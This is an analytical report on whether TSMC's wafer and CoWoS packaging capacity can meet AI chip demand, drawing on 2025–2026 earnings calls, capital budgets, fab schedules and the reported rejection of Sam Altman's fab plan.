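# TSMC's position on whether its wafer and CoWoS packaging capacity can meet AI demand

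## How AI chips are made and how TSMC decides how much to build

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker and makes nearly all the leading AI chips. It says that AI demand is real and exceeds what it can supply, but that it will build only for demand it has checked itself. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported that on the October 2026 results call, C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, said the gap between demand and supply was still large. Wei could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC kept building.

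TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, and TSMC makes them. Most of these accelerators go into data centres owned by cloud service providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which TSMC calls its "customers' customers". High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21%, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), which transcribes much of the October earnings call in Chinese.

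### From wafer to finished package

An AI accelerator starts on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. Machines in a fab (a chip factory) build the circuits of many identical processors on the wafer, layer by layer, and another machine later cuts the wafer into individual chips. AI processors need a leading-edge node, one of the newest generations of the manufacturing process. TSMC's leading-edge nodes are N5, N3 and N2, named after 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, though these numbers no longer match the size of any part of the chip.

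The processor needs HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it, to supply data fast enough. The stacks come from memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, not from TSMC. But each stack sits on a base die, a chip that manages traffic in and out of the memory, and on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei listed HBM base dies among the products that use N3. Some of the memory therefore depends on the same wafer lines as the accelerators it will serve.

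CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate) joins the parts in roughly the order its name gives. TSMC makes a thin connecting layer, in the form of a wafer, with wiring far finer than a circuit board can carry. Machines place processors and HBM stacks side by side on that layer, cut it into separate units, and mount each unit on a substrate, the base that connects it to the rest of the computer. CoWoS is one of several methods called advanced packaging, and TSMC sells it alongside wafer-making.

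A faulty package can waste a good processor and several good memory stacks, so yield (the share of packages that work) matters a great deal. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) puts it above 98%. At that level, fewer than one package in fifty fails, so better yields could add almost nothing to supply, and more packages have to come from more or faster packaging lines.

Every accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of these limits output. Suppose that in one month TSMC makes processors for 100,000 accelerators, memory makers deliver enough HBM for 90,000, and the CoWoS lines can package 70,000. Customers would get 70,000 accelerators, and extra wafers would only add to the stock of unpackaged processors. If TSMC then expanded packaging capacity to 100,000, output would rise only to 90,000, because memory would have become the limit.

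The limit has shifted between wafer supply and packaging. In January 2026, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei named TSMC's wafer supply as the bottleneck. Six months later, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he described packaging as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering an analyst's question about EMIB-T, a rival packaging method from Intel. Wei welcomed it because customers who can get packaging elsewhere can buy more TSMC wafers, which make up most of its business. Chief executives rarely welcome a competitor's product, so his response makes the packaging shortage more credible than his statement alone would.

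Shortages elsewhere in the supply chain can also hold up a product. On the same July call, Wei mentioned shortages of testers, the machines that check finished chips, and of power-management chips, which AI data centres use in large numbers and TSMC makes on decades-old nodes. In June he had told reporters that power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers were all under strain, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*. He said of TSMC's own role, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck", as quoted by Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*.

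### Counting capacity

The industry counts capacity in wafers per month. For a fab, these are wafers of finished circuits at a given node, while for CoWoS they are wafers of the connecting layer, so adding the two figures makes no sense. The same budget buys less fab capacity with each generation. TSMC costs its fabs in blocks of 1,000 wafers a month, and its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in January that a block costs substantially more at N2 than at N3 and will cost more again at A14, the node after N2.

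Announcements and forecasts often speak of capacity "doubling", and the word is ambiguous. Take an invented case. A company's packaging lines run at 15,000 wafers a month at the start of a year and rise evenly to 30,000 by the end of it. The monthly rate has doubled. But the average rate over the year was 22,500, so the year's output is

22,500 × 12 = 270,000 wafers,

and not the 360,000 that twelve months at the final rate would give. If the lines had run at a steady 15,000 the year before, for 180,000 wafers, then output has grown by half. Now let the company add nothing at all in the following year. Output still climbs to 360,000, a third more, because the lines run at the higher rate from January. Two people could describe the first year as a doubling and as 50% growth and both be right, and anyone who multiplied the year-end rate by twelve would overstate that year's supply by a third.

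In 张's transcript of the October 2026 call, Wei expected the *annual capacity* of the N2 family to more than double in 2027. 郑, reporting the same call, wrote that *annual output* would double. Output is what the lines actually make, which is close to capacity in a shortage but can differ from it while a new fab is still ramping up.

The number of accelerators TSMC can package from each wafer also depends on package size, which is growing. Wei said in October that TSMC was already producing CoWoS packages five times the size of a reticle and was developing versions nine and fourteen times that size. A reticle here means the largest area that a standard chip-printing machine exposes at once, about 26 by 33 mm. A 300 mm wafer has enough area for at most 16 of the smallest of these packages or 5 of the largest, and fewer fit in practice because the wafer is round. A customer that moved from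 the smallest to the largest would need about three times as many wafers for the same number of packages, though each package would hold more computing power.

TSMC can also raise capacity at one node by lowering it at another, as it has been doing by converting N5 tools to make N3 wafers. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported from the October call that the company's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. Part of that capacity can double in a year when the total grows by this much.

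### How long new capacity takes

Wei often says there are "no shortcuts" to adding capacity. On TSMC's April 2026 call, he told analysts that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, meaning to bring its output to full volume. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by January 2026, but it still had to install the tools and planned volume production for the second half of 2027.

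Wei's longer figure, more than five years, covers developing a technology and a product to use it, preparing the capacity and ramping to high volume. He gave it on TSMC's July call, and said a node like A14 takes five to seven years. Customers' own work takes up much of that time. Wei said in January that they need two or three years to learn to use a new process fully in a design, and then a year or two to ramp the product. They therefore have to bring TSMC their plans years ahead, which is one reason it knows a good deal about what they intend to make.

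Wei said that money spent in 2026 would contribute "almost none" to supply that year and a little in 2027, with most of the contribution coming in 2028 and 2029. To increase supply in the meantime, TSMC can get more wafers out of its existing fabs, convert tools from one node to another, and use N7, N5 and N3 lines to support one another, but these measures can't replace a new fab.

### How TSMC estimates demand

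When a foundry decides how much capacity to build, it has to guess at orders several years ahead. TSMC starts with the forecasts and product roadmaps that its customers share because they need capacity to be ready when their chip designs are.

TSMC then talks to the cloud service providers that buy the designers' chips. Wei said on TSMC's January call that he had spent much of the previous three or four months talking to customers and their customers, including all of the cloud providers. He asked the providers how they used AI and whether it helped their business, and they showed him evidence that it did. One credited AI with growth in its social media and software. Wei also looked into their finances and reported that they "are very rich".

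The obvious weakness of these talks is that the cloud providers want chips. When Wei asked one of them about electricity, it said that it had been planning its power supply for five or six years, that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck, and that he should not pay attention to anything else. That may well have been true, but a buyer short of chips would say the same thing even if it weren't.

TSMC's planners assess the market both top-down and bottom-up. Wei did not define these terms on these calls, but a top-down estimate usually starts with the whole market and works out the company's share, while a bottom-up estimate adds up demand by customer and product. Wei said in January that TSMC looks at the overall trend to decide how much to build, which suggests that it does not rely only on the sum of customers' requests.

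In July he explained why it can't. He believes every customer tells him the truth, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth". He said that chief executives have to be aggressive and that their numbers reflect it. Honest forecasts can also count the same order more than once. Suppose three chip designers each expect to win the same cloud provider's order for 100,000 accelerators. Their forecasts to TSMC add up to 300,000, but the provider buys 100,000. During a shortage, customers also have a motive to ask for more than they need, in the hope of getting enough.

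TSMC therefore makes what Wei calls a judgment, which he said "might not be correct". This implies that TSMC's own figure is below the total of the requests, but he gave no percentage, and nobody outside the company can say how large the reduction is.

Finally, TSMC checks whether data centres will be ready to install and power the chips. In January it looked at the supply of power, generating turbines, racks and cooling systems. By July it was following the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings, locations and racks, to make sure that its chips would not go into inventory. Chips in a warehouse still count as sales, so sales alone are a poor measure of use, and a customer with a full warehouse will eventually cut its orders. By October, according to 张's transcript, TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power at American sites. Wei said the feedback was good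 and the cloud providers were well prepared.

The inspections are better evidence than the conversations, because it is hard to exaggerate a data centre's progress to someone who can see it. But TSMC has published only Wei's verdict, not the findings. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) covered the inspections and also cited a June report that construction had begun on only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. The two accounts may be compatible, if TSMC's chips are going to the half where construction has begun. According to 박, TSMC said in October that its own estimate of demand still exceeded supply after allowing for the cloud providers' spending, finances, construction and power.

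It is less clear how much competitors affect the decision. In April, Wei told an analyst that TSMC prepares capacity to meet its customers' demand, not because of its rivals. In July, asked a similar question, he said the company considers the competition every time it thinks about business. TSMC did not normally add capacity to a node once that node had reached its target, but it is now building new N3 fabs more than three years after N3 entered production because it judged that AI demand required them.

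### The cost of an idle fab

All this checking makes sense because most of a fab's cost comes before its first sale. Accountants spread that cost over several years as depreciation, and the charge stays the same whether or not the machines run.

A hypothetical fab that can make 30,000 wafers a month has $18 billion of equipment, written off over five years, so its depreciation is $3.6 billion a year. That is $10,000 per wafer if the fab runs full, at 360,000 wafers a year, and $20,000 if it runs half empty, before materials, power and staff. The numbers for real fabs differ, but Huang's comments are consistent with this pattern. In January he put high utilisation first among the factors behind TSMC's improved profits, and in April he said that margins on a node are generally very high once its equipment has fully depreciated.

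When an analyst raised the talk of an AI bubble in January, Wei took the question to be whether the demand was real, and replied "I'm also very nervous about it". TSMC was about to spend more than $50 billion in a single year, and Wei said that doing so carelessly would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". Long lead times add to the risk, because a fab approved in 2026 depends on demand in 2028 and later. Asked whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row, Wei said that he did not know, though AI looked to him as if it would go on for many years.

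TSMC can manage that uncertainty by choosing where to build before deciding when. It bought a second large piece of land in Arizona and in July announced more fabs for the state, but Wei would not give analysts a firm timetable. He said that TSMC had a plan and that the schedule would depend on the market and customers' needs.

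## What TSMC has told investors about the shortage, 2023 to 2026

On every quarterly earnings call from October 2025 to October 2026, Wei said that TSMC could not meet demand from its AI customers. He said he hoped the shortage would ease in 2028 to 2029, the only timeframe he gave. Meanwhile, TSMC kept raising its growth forecasts, and its revenue kept meeting or exceeding the top of the range it had forecast three months earlier.

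### Before October 2025

The shortage began before those calls. Brett Simpson of the research firm Arete told Wei in January 2026 that TSMC had been short of supply for its AI customers since 2024, and Wei did not dispute it. Part of the cause is that TSMC's spending did not grow in 2024. Huang said on TSMC's January call that the company had spent $101 billion on fabs and tools over the previous three years, including $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, which leaves about $30 billion for 2023. Fabs take so long to build that the flat spending in 2024 still limits supply in 2026.

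Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan raised the same worry on TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). He said revenue had grown 50% since its 2022 peak, while annual spending had grown only about 10%. Huang replied that revenue should grow faster than spending if TSMC does its job right, and that a company of its size was unlikely to raise spending suddenly in any one year. Three months later, TSMC budgeted about a third more for 2026 than it had spent in 2025.

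On the October call, Hariharan recalled that TSMC had talked a year earlier of doubling its CoWoS packaging capacity. He said even that didn't seem to be enough, and asked how much TSMC would add in 2026. Wei did not correct the recollection or give a figure, but said he would probably have one the next year. He did not give one on the January, April or July calls.

If TSMC doubled CoWoS capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, it ended 2025 with four times its end-2023 capacity. It did not report reaching that level on any of its calls from October 2025 to July 2026, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence such as packaging revenue. Huang said in January 2026 that advanced packaging brought in about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025. Total revenue grew from roughly $90 billion to $122 billion, so packaging revenue grew from about $7 billion to a little over $12 billion,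 a rise of roughly 70%.

Doubling capacity two years in a row would have produced more growth than that. If the monthly rate had started 2024 at 1, risen evenly to 2 by the end of that year and then to 4 by the end of 2025, it would have averaged 1.5 in 2024 and 3 in 2025, so output in 2025 would have been 100% higher than in 2024. But Huang's figure covers other packaging methods as well as CoWoS, and these may have grown more slowly. The revenue is consistent with a large expansion of CoWoS, but it isn't enough to confirm a fourfold one.

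### Wafers, not power

In October 2025, Wei said that AI demand was stronger than he had thought three months earlier, and that capacity was now very tight in both wafer production (the front end) and packaging (the back end). He also said that AI was at too early a stage for anyone to forecast it well, and his own plan for N3 soon changed. When an analyst asked about N3, he had said that TSMC would get more from its existing N5 and N3 lines and use its new buildings for N2. But by April 2026 TSMC was adding three N3 fabs, and in October, according to 张, it announced another in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028.

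Analysts also wanted to know whether data centres would run short of electricity before they ran short of chips. In January Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked how many gigawatts of data centres TSMC's forecast could support. Wei gave no number, but said the bottleneck was still TSMC's wafer supply, "not the power consumption. Not yet", and that the United States had plenty of power.

Wei is a much more reliable source on wafers than on power. He knows TSMC's order book, but for electricity he relied on what cloud providers told him and on TSMC's checks of their suppliers. His "not yet" also allowed that his view might change, and by June he said power was among the things under strain. Even so, TSMC's October estimate accounted for power and still put demand above supply.

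TSMC also used the January call to give its only estimate of when the shortage might ease. Simpson asked whether the higher spending in 2026 might bring supply and demand into balance in 2027. Wei said he hoped the gap would narrow in 2028 and 2029, when most of the new supply is due.

TSMC corrected parts of the transcript after the call, including the sentence about increasing capacity "significantly" in 2028 and 2029, so the company reviewed that commitment and kept it. The commitment concerns supply, but the shortage also depends on demand. If orders for 2028 grow as fast as capacity, customers will still be short of chips even if TSMC expands as promised.

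When Hariharan asked again about 2027 on TSMC's April call, Wei said he expected supply to remain very tight. He said advanced packaging was also very tight, and that TSMC was working with outside packaging companies to increase capacity. He also said TSMC did not favour some customers over others while capacity was short. By July, TSMC was working with customers to divide wafers between CPUs (general-purpose processors), GPUs and other accelerators, which all need the same leading-edge nodes.

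### Packaging and Intel's EMIB-T

Wei was more welcoming of Intel's packaging technology in July than in April. In April, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley told him that some customers were considering EMIB for very large packages, and asked whether TSMC was comfortable letting Intel package chips that TSMC had made. Wei granted that competitors had attractive technology and said that more choice for customers would mean more business for TSMC, but added that the company didn't leave any business on the table. On TSMC's July call, he said that packaging was holding back his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's EMIB-T, saying he hoped Intel would succeed and take on some of the packaging work.

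Haas Liu of Bank of America raised the risk that a rival that wins a customer's packaging might go on to win its wafers. Wei answered that the two were different businesses, and that if one led to the other, the packaging company ASE would be competing with TSMC for wafers too. The comparison is weak because Intel runs leading-edge fabs and ASE does not. Wei had given a better answer earlier on the call, when he said that choosing a chipmaking technology is not like buying milk at 7-Eleven. Switching takes about five years, so a firm that sends its packaging to Intel can't quickly send its wafers there too.

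In October, according to 张, Wei said that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, and that he believed no other company was yet producing packages five times the size of a reticle. An analyst asked whether TSMC would take on the work if a competitor failed to deliver. Wei didn't answer directly, but said that getting customers' products to market was the first priority. TSMC seems to welcome help with the packages it can't make now, but to want the work back once it has the production lines.

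### A gap without a number

In July, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts were assuming that demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true gap was much larger. Wei said that TSMC had no number to share but that the gap was "very big". He began to compare it with the memory shortage, then stopped.

The calls are good evidence of what TSMC's managers will stand behind in front of their shareholders, but they don't show how large the shortage is. In both October 2025 and July 2026, Wei said he was working "very hard" to narrow the gap, and he would presumably say the same whether the gap was 10% or 60%.

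Price also makes the gap harder to measure. "Demand" on these calls means what customers would buy at TSMC's prices, and some of those orders would disappear at higher ones. TSMC could eliminate the gap by raising prices far enough, but it has chosen to raise them slowly and ration its wafers. Wei said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that his customers could not survive it. He envied the 86% gross margin of one memory company, when TSMC's own was about 68%.

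Hariharan asked in July whether TSMC would still be short of capacity at the end of 2027. Wei joked that he was being asked for a guarantee, then said he thought demand would be very strong until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip along the way. He did not say when supply would meet demand.

Three months later 박 reported that TSMC saw no sign of slowing demand and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with 郑's report that Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. Wei may have been thinking of the years after 2027, when the new fabs open. By either account, TSMC gave customers no reason to expect relief before 2028.

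TSMC had reasons to sound confident in October. Asian chip shares were falling, as 박 described, because investors feared that AI companies might slow their development or fail to finance their data centres. The shortage also helps TSMC bargain, because customers who believe capacity is scarce will order early and argue less about price. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who thought the October call mattered most for how openly TSMC now asserted the power that its technology and scale give it. But TSMC can't invent revenue, and its sales have so far supported what Wei said.

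| Date | What TSMC said about capacity | Date given for relief | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as Hariharan recalled it | CoWoS capacity to double | None recalled | Packaging still very tight in October 2025 |
| October 2025 | Wafers and packaging both very tight | None | Still short in January |
| January 2026 | Wafers are the bottleneck, not power | 2028 to 2029, as a hope | Too early to tell |
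| April 2026 | Wafers and packaging very tight, with no relief in 2027 | None | By October, TSMC expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026 |
| July 2026 | Packaging limits customers' growth; gap "very big" | None | Gap still large in October |
| October 2026 | Gap still large and may widen or narrow | None reported | Too early to tell |

### How TSMC's forecasts rose

TSMC did give numbers for its own sales. In January it expected 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30% in dollar terms. It raised that forecast to above 30% in April, slightly above 40% in July, and about 44% in October. Revenue in 2025 was $122 billion, so the January forecast implied about $159 billion for 2026 and the October forecast about $176 billion. The quarterly forecasts were cautious too. For the third quarter of 2026, TSMC predicted $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion and took in $46.7 billion.

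TSMC could sell $17 billion more than it expected to, despite having no spare capacity, partly because it ran its fabs harder. Huang said in April that utilisation had been higher than expected. But revenue also rises when each wafer costs more, so the 44% revenue growth for 2026 does not mean 44% more chips. Simpson estimated in January that TSMC's average wafer price rose by around 20% in 2025, for the second year running, partly because customers were moving to newer, more expensive nodes. If he was right, TSMC needed only about 13% more wafers to raise its revenue by 36% that year (1.36 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.13).

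Early in 2025, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow at a compound annual rate in the mid-40s percent from 2024 to 2029. In October, Wei said the outlook was "a little bit better than that". He raised the forecast to the mid-to-high 50s in January 2026 and pointed to the upper end of that range in April. Asked again in July, he said only that it was "stronger and stronger and stronger", and explained that he gave no number because it kept increasing.

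Over five years the revision makes a large difference:

1.45⁵ ≈ 6.4

1.57⁵ ≈ 9.5

AI accelerator revenue in 2029 would be 6.4 times its 2024 level if it grew 45% a year and 9.5 times if it grew 57% a year. Revenue in 2029 would therefore be almost 50% higher at the faster rate.

TSMC includes GPUs, other data-centre accelerators and HBM controllers in this forecast, but not CPUs. Wei said in April that TSMC could not tell which of the server CPUs it made were for AI. Agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions) needs more CPUs, so some of the growth in AI demand now falls outside the forecast.

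The forecast is also a poor guide to how fast computing power will grow. In October 2025 Lu said that the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, was growing much faster than TSMC's expected AI revenue, and asked whether supply would fall further behind. Wei said that each new node and chip design handles more tokens. When Lu asked whether these improvements could meet the exponential growth, Wei replied "Exactly". In January 2026 he said he had lost track of token growth, but that each new generation of Nvidia's chips performs two or three times as well as the last. He was surely right that each dollar of TSMC's revenue represents more computing power every year, but these gains were not enough to close the gap between supply and demand, which was still large a year after the October exchange.

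TSMC's January forecast for its total revenue now looks too low. The company expected revenue to grow by nearly 25% a year from 2024 to 2029, which would roughly triple it. Revenue grew 36% in 2025, and with another 44% in 2026 it will have almost doubled in two years. TSMC could then reach the 2029 figure by growing just 16% a year. When Wei gave the forecast, he told analysts that TSMC "used to be conservative". In July he said that the next few years would be very good for business, which is hard to reconcile with growth falling from 44% to 16%.

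## What TSMC agreed to build, and its dismissal of Altman's fab plan

TSMC doubled its yearly spending on fabs and tools between 2024 and 2026, and in October 2026 it said it had nearly 20 fabs under way. It would not have done this if it doubted AI demand. But it had also turned down a much larger plan that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly brought to it around the start of 2024, and it has given no firm dates for much of what it has announced since.

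### Two years of rising budgets

Capital expenditure, the spending on fabs and tools, is better evidence of what TSMC believes than Wei's answers to analysts, because TSMC loses the money if it is wrong. In January 2026 it budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion for the year, up from $40.9 billion in 2025, and in April it said it would spend near the top of that range. On its July call, TSMC raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and in October it kept that range.

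Wei attributed the July budget increase to higher customer demand and more expensive tools. He did not say how much each contributed, so the dollar increase overstates the added capacity by an unknown amount. The midpoint of the budget range rose from $54 billion to $62 billion. If prices had risen 5% across the whole budget, $62 billion would have bought what $59 billion bought in January, and $3 billion of the $8 billion increase would have added no capacity. Capacity at N2 also costs more than the same capacity at N3, so TSMC is adding less than twice as much capacity a year as it did in 2024.

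TSMC's budget is also only a plan. According to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. That is almost as much as it spent in all of 2025. To reach even the bottom of its budgeted range, it had to spend another $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, more than the $15.7 billion it spent in its highest quarter of the year so far.

Set against revenue, the increase looks much less bold:

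| Year | Capital expenditure | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | about $90 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122 billion | 34% |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion (budget) | about $176 billion (forecast) | 34–36% |

TSMC has expanded roughly as fast as its sales have grown, and it is investing about the same share of its income as it did in 2024. It could afford more. Its cash and securities rose from $98 billion at the end of 2025 to $126 billion at the end of September 2026, during the most expensive building programme in its history. TSMC's expansion is therefore limited by its own judgment of demand and by how fast it can build and get tools, rather than by money. Huang said in July that he foresaw no bottleneck in the company's expansion plans, because it had worked with toolmakers well in advance. He was talking about the plans TSMC already had, so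 it remains unclear whether toolmakers could have supplied a much larger expansion.

In July, Sunny Lin of UBS asked for a three-year spending forecast like the one TSMC gave in 2021, but Huang declined to give one. In January he had said that spending over the next three years would be "significantly higher" than the $101 billion of the previous three, and in July he changed this to "even more significantly higher". This commits TSMC to very little, because it could spend $60 billion in 2026 and only $25 billion in each of the next two years, far less than it spent in 2025, and still pass $101 billion.

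In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete pointed out that TSMC's direct customers were investing in AI companies further down the chain, and asked whether TSMC would do the same. Wei said that so far it did not. A supplier that lends money to its buyers can overestimate demand, because some of their orders may depend on its loans. TSMC avoids that direct risk, but some of its orders may still depend on its customers' investments.

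### Arizona, fab by fab

TSMC first pledged $12 billion to Arizona in 2020 and had raised the figure to $65 billion by 2024. In March 2025 it added $100 billion for three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre, which brought the total to $165 billion. In July 2026 it added another $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion.

The latest addition is the least definite. Wei told analysts that it would pay for "four or more" further fabs, and agreed when Lin asked whether that number included packaging plants. He gave no firm schedule for any of them. The full $265 billion will take many years to spend, because it is more than four times TSMC's 2026 budget and TSMC is also building in Taiwan and Japan.

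Only the first Arizona fab makes chips today. The dates below are for the start of volume production, not for full output.

| Site | Node | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | N4, a version of N5 | Producing | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Built, with tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | N2 and A16, a later version of N2 | Under construction | By 2030, under the 2024 plan |
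| Arizona, fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Applying for permits in January 2026 | No firm date |
| Arizona, first packaging plant | Packaging | Applying for permits in January 2026 | No firm date |
| Arizona, July 2026 addition | N2 and newer, plus packaging | Announced | No firm date |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | N2 | Producing, with more phases to come | Since late 2025 |
| Tainan, Taiwan, first new fab | N3 | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
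| Tainan, Taiwan, second new fab | N3 | Announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | N3 | Under construction | 2028 |

In 2025 Wei said Arizona would hold about 30% of TSMC's capacity at N2 and newer nodes once the $165 billion plan was complete. He did not update the share in July 2026, when he announced the extra $100 billion. In 2026 the share is zero, because the one working fab in Arizona makes chips on an older node.

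The Arizona pledges are weaker evidence of TSMC's view of demand than its total spending is. TSMC announced the March 2025 addition at the White House beside President Trump, who was then threatening tariffs on imported chips. Wei says that customers' needs and "a necessary level of government support" guide all of TSMC's decisions to build abroad. A company under such pressure has reason to announce a large number and leave the timing open. But TSMC has brought forward the second fab's start, first to the second half of 2027 and then, 张 reported, to the third quarter, even though building there lowers its profits. In October Huang expected the cost of new overseas fabs to take 3 to 4 percentage points off gross margin in the next several years, up from about 2 points in 2026. TSMC would have little reason to take on that cost sooner if it thought the chips would go unsold.

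### Taiwan, Japan and the count of fabs

Most of the construction is still in Taiwan. TSMC starts each new node there because the early production lines need to work closely with its research teams. In July Wei said the company was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs on the island "over the next several years". He didn't say how many of the 13 were for wafers and how many for packaging, so the number can't be converted into wafers per month.

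In October Wei said how many fabs TSMC was building worldwide, but reports of the number differ. In 张's transcript he says nearly 20 fabs are under construction, but the article above the transcript has him saying nearly 25 projects, and 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) also puts the number of fabs at nearly 25. The lower figure fits the rest of the transcript better, because Wei went on to say that TSMC would build 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, a total of 18 or 19. If those are the same fabs, some of the "nearly 20" are probably still plans. Even so, TSMC usually builds four or five at a time, so this is a very large increase.

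The N3 fabs are the clearest sign that TSMC changed its mind. In January it had not chosen a node for its second fab in Japan, and by April it had assigned that fab to N3. It also plans to close two old 6-inch and 8-inch wafer fabs in Taiwan and use the space for leading-edge work. TSMC told investors in April that it could still supply all existing customers without those two fabs.

### Packaging, inside and outside TSMC

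TSMC sets aside 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget for advanced packaging, testing, mask-making (masks carry the patterns printed on wafers) and other items. That comes to between $6 billion and $13 billion, and TSMC does not say how much of it goes to packaging. When Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked for a separate packaging figure in July, Wei said he needed the flexibility. TSMC moves money to whichever tools are in short supply, and some products had begun to need many more testers than it expected.

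TSMC also sends some packaging work to outside companies, though when Wei mentioned them in April he named none and gave no volumes. In October the news site that published 张's results report carried a headline about a $2 billion TSMC order to GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, for silicon interposers, the connecting layers in CoWoS packages. According to the headline, interposer production had moved to the United States for the first time. GlobalFoundries does not compete at the leading edge, so TSMC can give it this work without helping a rival in its main business. The order is substantial beside a packaging budget of at most $13 billion, but without knowing how many years it covers, nobody can say how many packages it would support.

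### Altman's visit

In late 2023 Altman began looking for partners to build chip factories and data centres around the world. Metz and Mickle described the campaign in *Behind OpenAI's Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity* (New York Times, September 2024), relying on nine people close to OpenAI's discussions. Under the original plan, the United Arab Emirates would pay for several chip plants, which can cost up to $43 billion each. This would lower costs for chipmakers such as TSMC, and Nvidia could sell more chips, which OpenAI and others would put in new data centres.

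According to the report, which the Oman Observer (2024) reprinted in full, Altman visited TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan soon after he started raising money. He told executives that his vision, which included 36 chip plants and additional data centres, would take $7 trillion and many years. Two people briefed on the conversation gave this account, and one said the plan struck the company's leaders as ridiculous and earned Altman a nickname among them, "podcasting bro".

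The only source for the nickname is one anonymous person who had been briefed on the meeting and may not have been in the room. Metz and Mickle did not name any executive who used it, so attributing it to Wei goes beyond the evidence. TSMC's spokesman, Will Moss, told them that the company was open to discussing expansion but was focusing on its existing projects. His quoted reply did not address the nickname.

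Wei publicly gave his own view three months before the report appeared, at the shareholders' meeting that TSMC (2024) held on 4 June 2024, the day he became chairman. According to Tom's Hardware's *New TSMC chairman CC Wei brands OpenAI's Sam Altman 'too aggressive'* (2024), the Bloomberg columnist Tim Culpan asked him about Altman's plans for AI fabs. Wei answered that Altman was "too aggressive for me to believe". Business Insider's *Sam Altman's $7 trillion chip ambitions are 'too aggressive,' TSMC chief says* (2024) has the same words, quoted from Reuters. Wei was judging the size of the plan, and his remark was much milder than the nickname. Two years later he also called his customers' chief executives aggressive.

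The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC* gives a more specific reason for the refusal. TSMC feared that it could not keep so many fabs at least 80% full. That fits the economics of an underused fab, since equipment that costs $10,000 per wafer when the fab is full costs $12,500 per wafer at 80%.

OpenAI disputed the sum. Its spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times that the company had never considered multitrillion-dollar projects and was exploring something "on the scale of hundreds of billions", but added that the whole world's AI infrastructure could cost trillions over several decades. The two accounts may be compatible if Altman was describing the spending needed worldwide and his listeners took it as a proposal from OpenAI. Or he may have asked for trillions and then retreated, since the nine people said he had scaled his ambition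 down to hundreds of billions by September. Nobody has published a record of the meeting that would show which explanation is right.

### Who turned out to be right

It is tempting to compare Altman's $7 trillion with TSMC's $265 billion and conclude that TSMC still thinks he was wrong by a factor of 26. That isn't a fair comparison, because his figure included data centres, which TSMC does not build. At the top price of $43 billion each, the 36 plants would have cost

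36 × $43 billion ≈ $1.5 trillion,

so more than three-quarters of the $7 trillion must have been for other things.

Even $1.5 trillion is more than ten times what TSMC will spend from 2024 to 2026, which will be between $131 billion and $135 billion if it meets its budget. At $64 billion a year, it would need 24 years to pay for Altman's 36 plants. Its Arizona pledge, most of which has no timetable, would cover about a sixth of the cost.

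Altman's plan looks better when measured by the number of fabs, because TSMC's "nearly 20" is more than half of his 36. But TSMC's figure includes packaging plants, and its fabs may be smaller or cheaper than the ones in Altman's plan. At four or more for $100 billion, they cost an average of $25 billion each at most. The timelines do little to settle the comparison, since Altman reportedly spoke of "many years" and TSMC speaks of "several".

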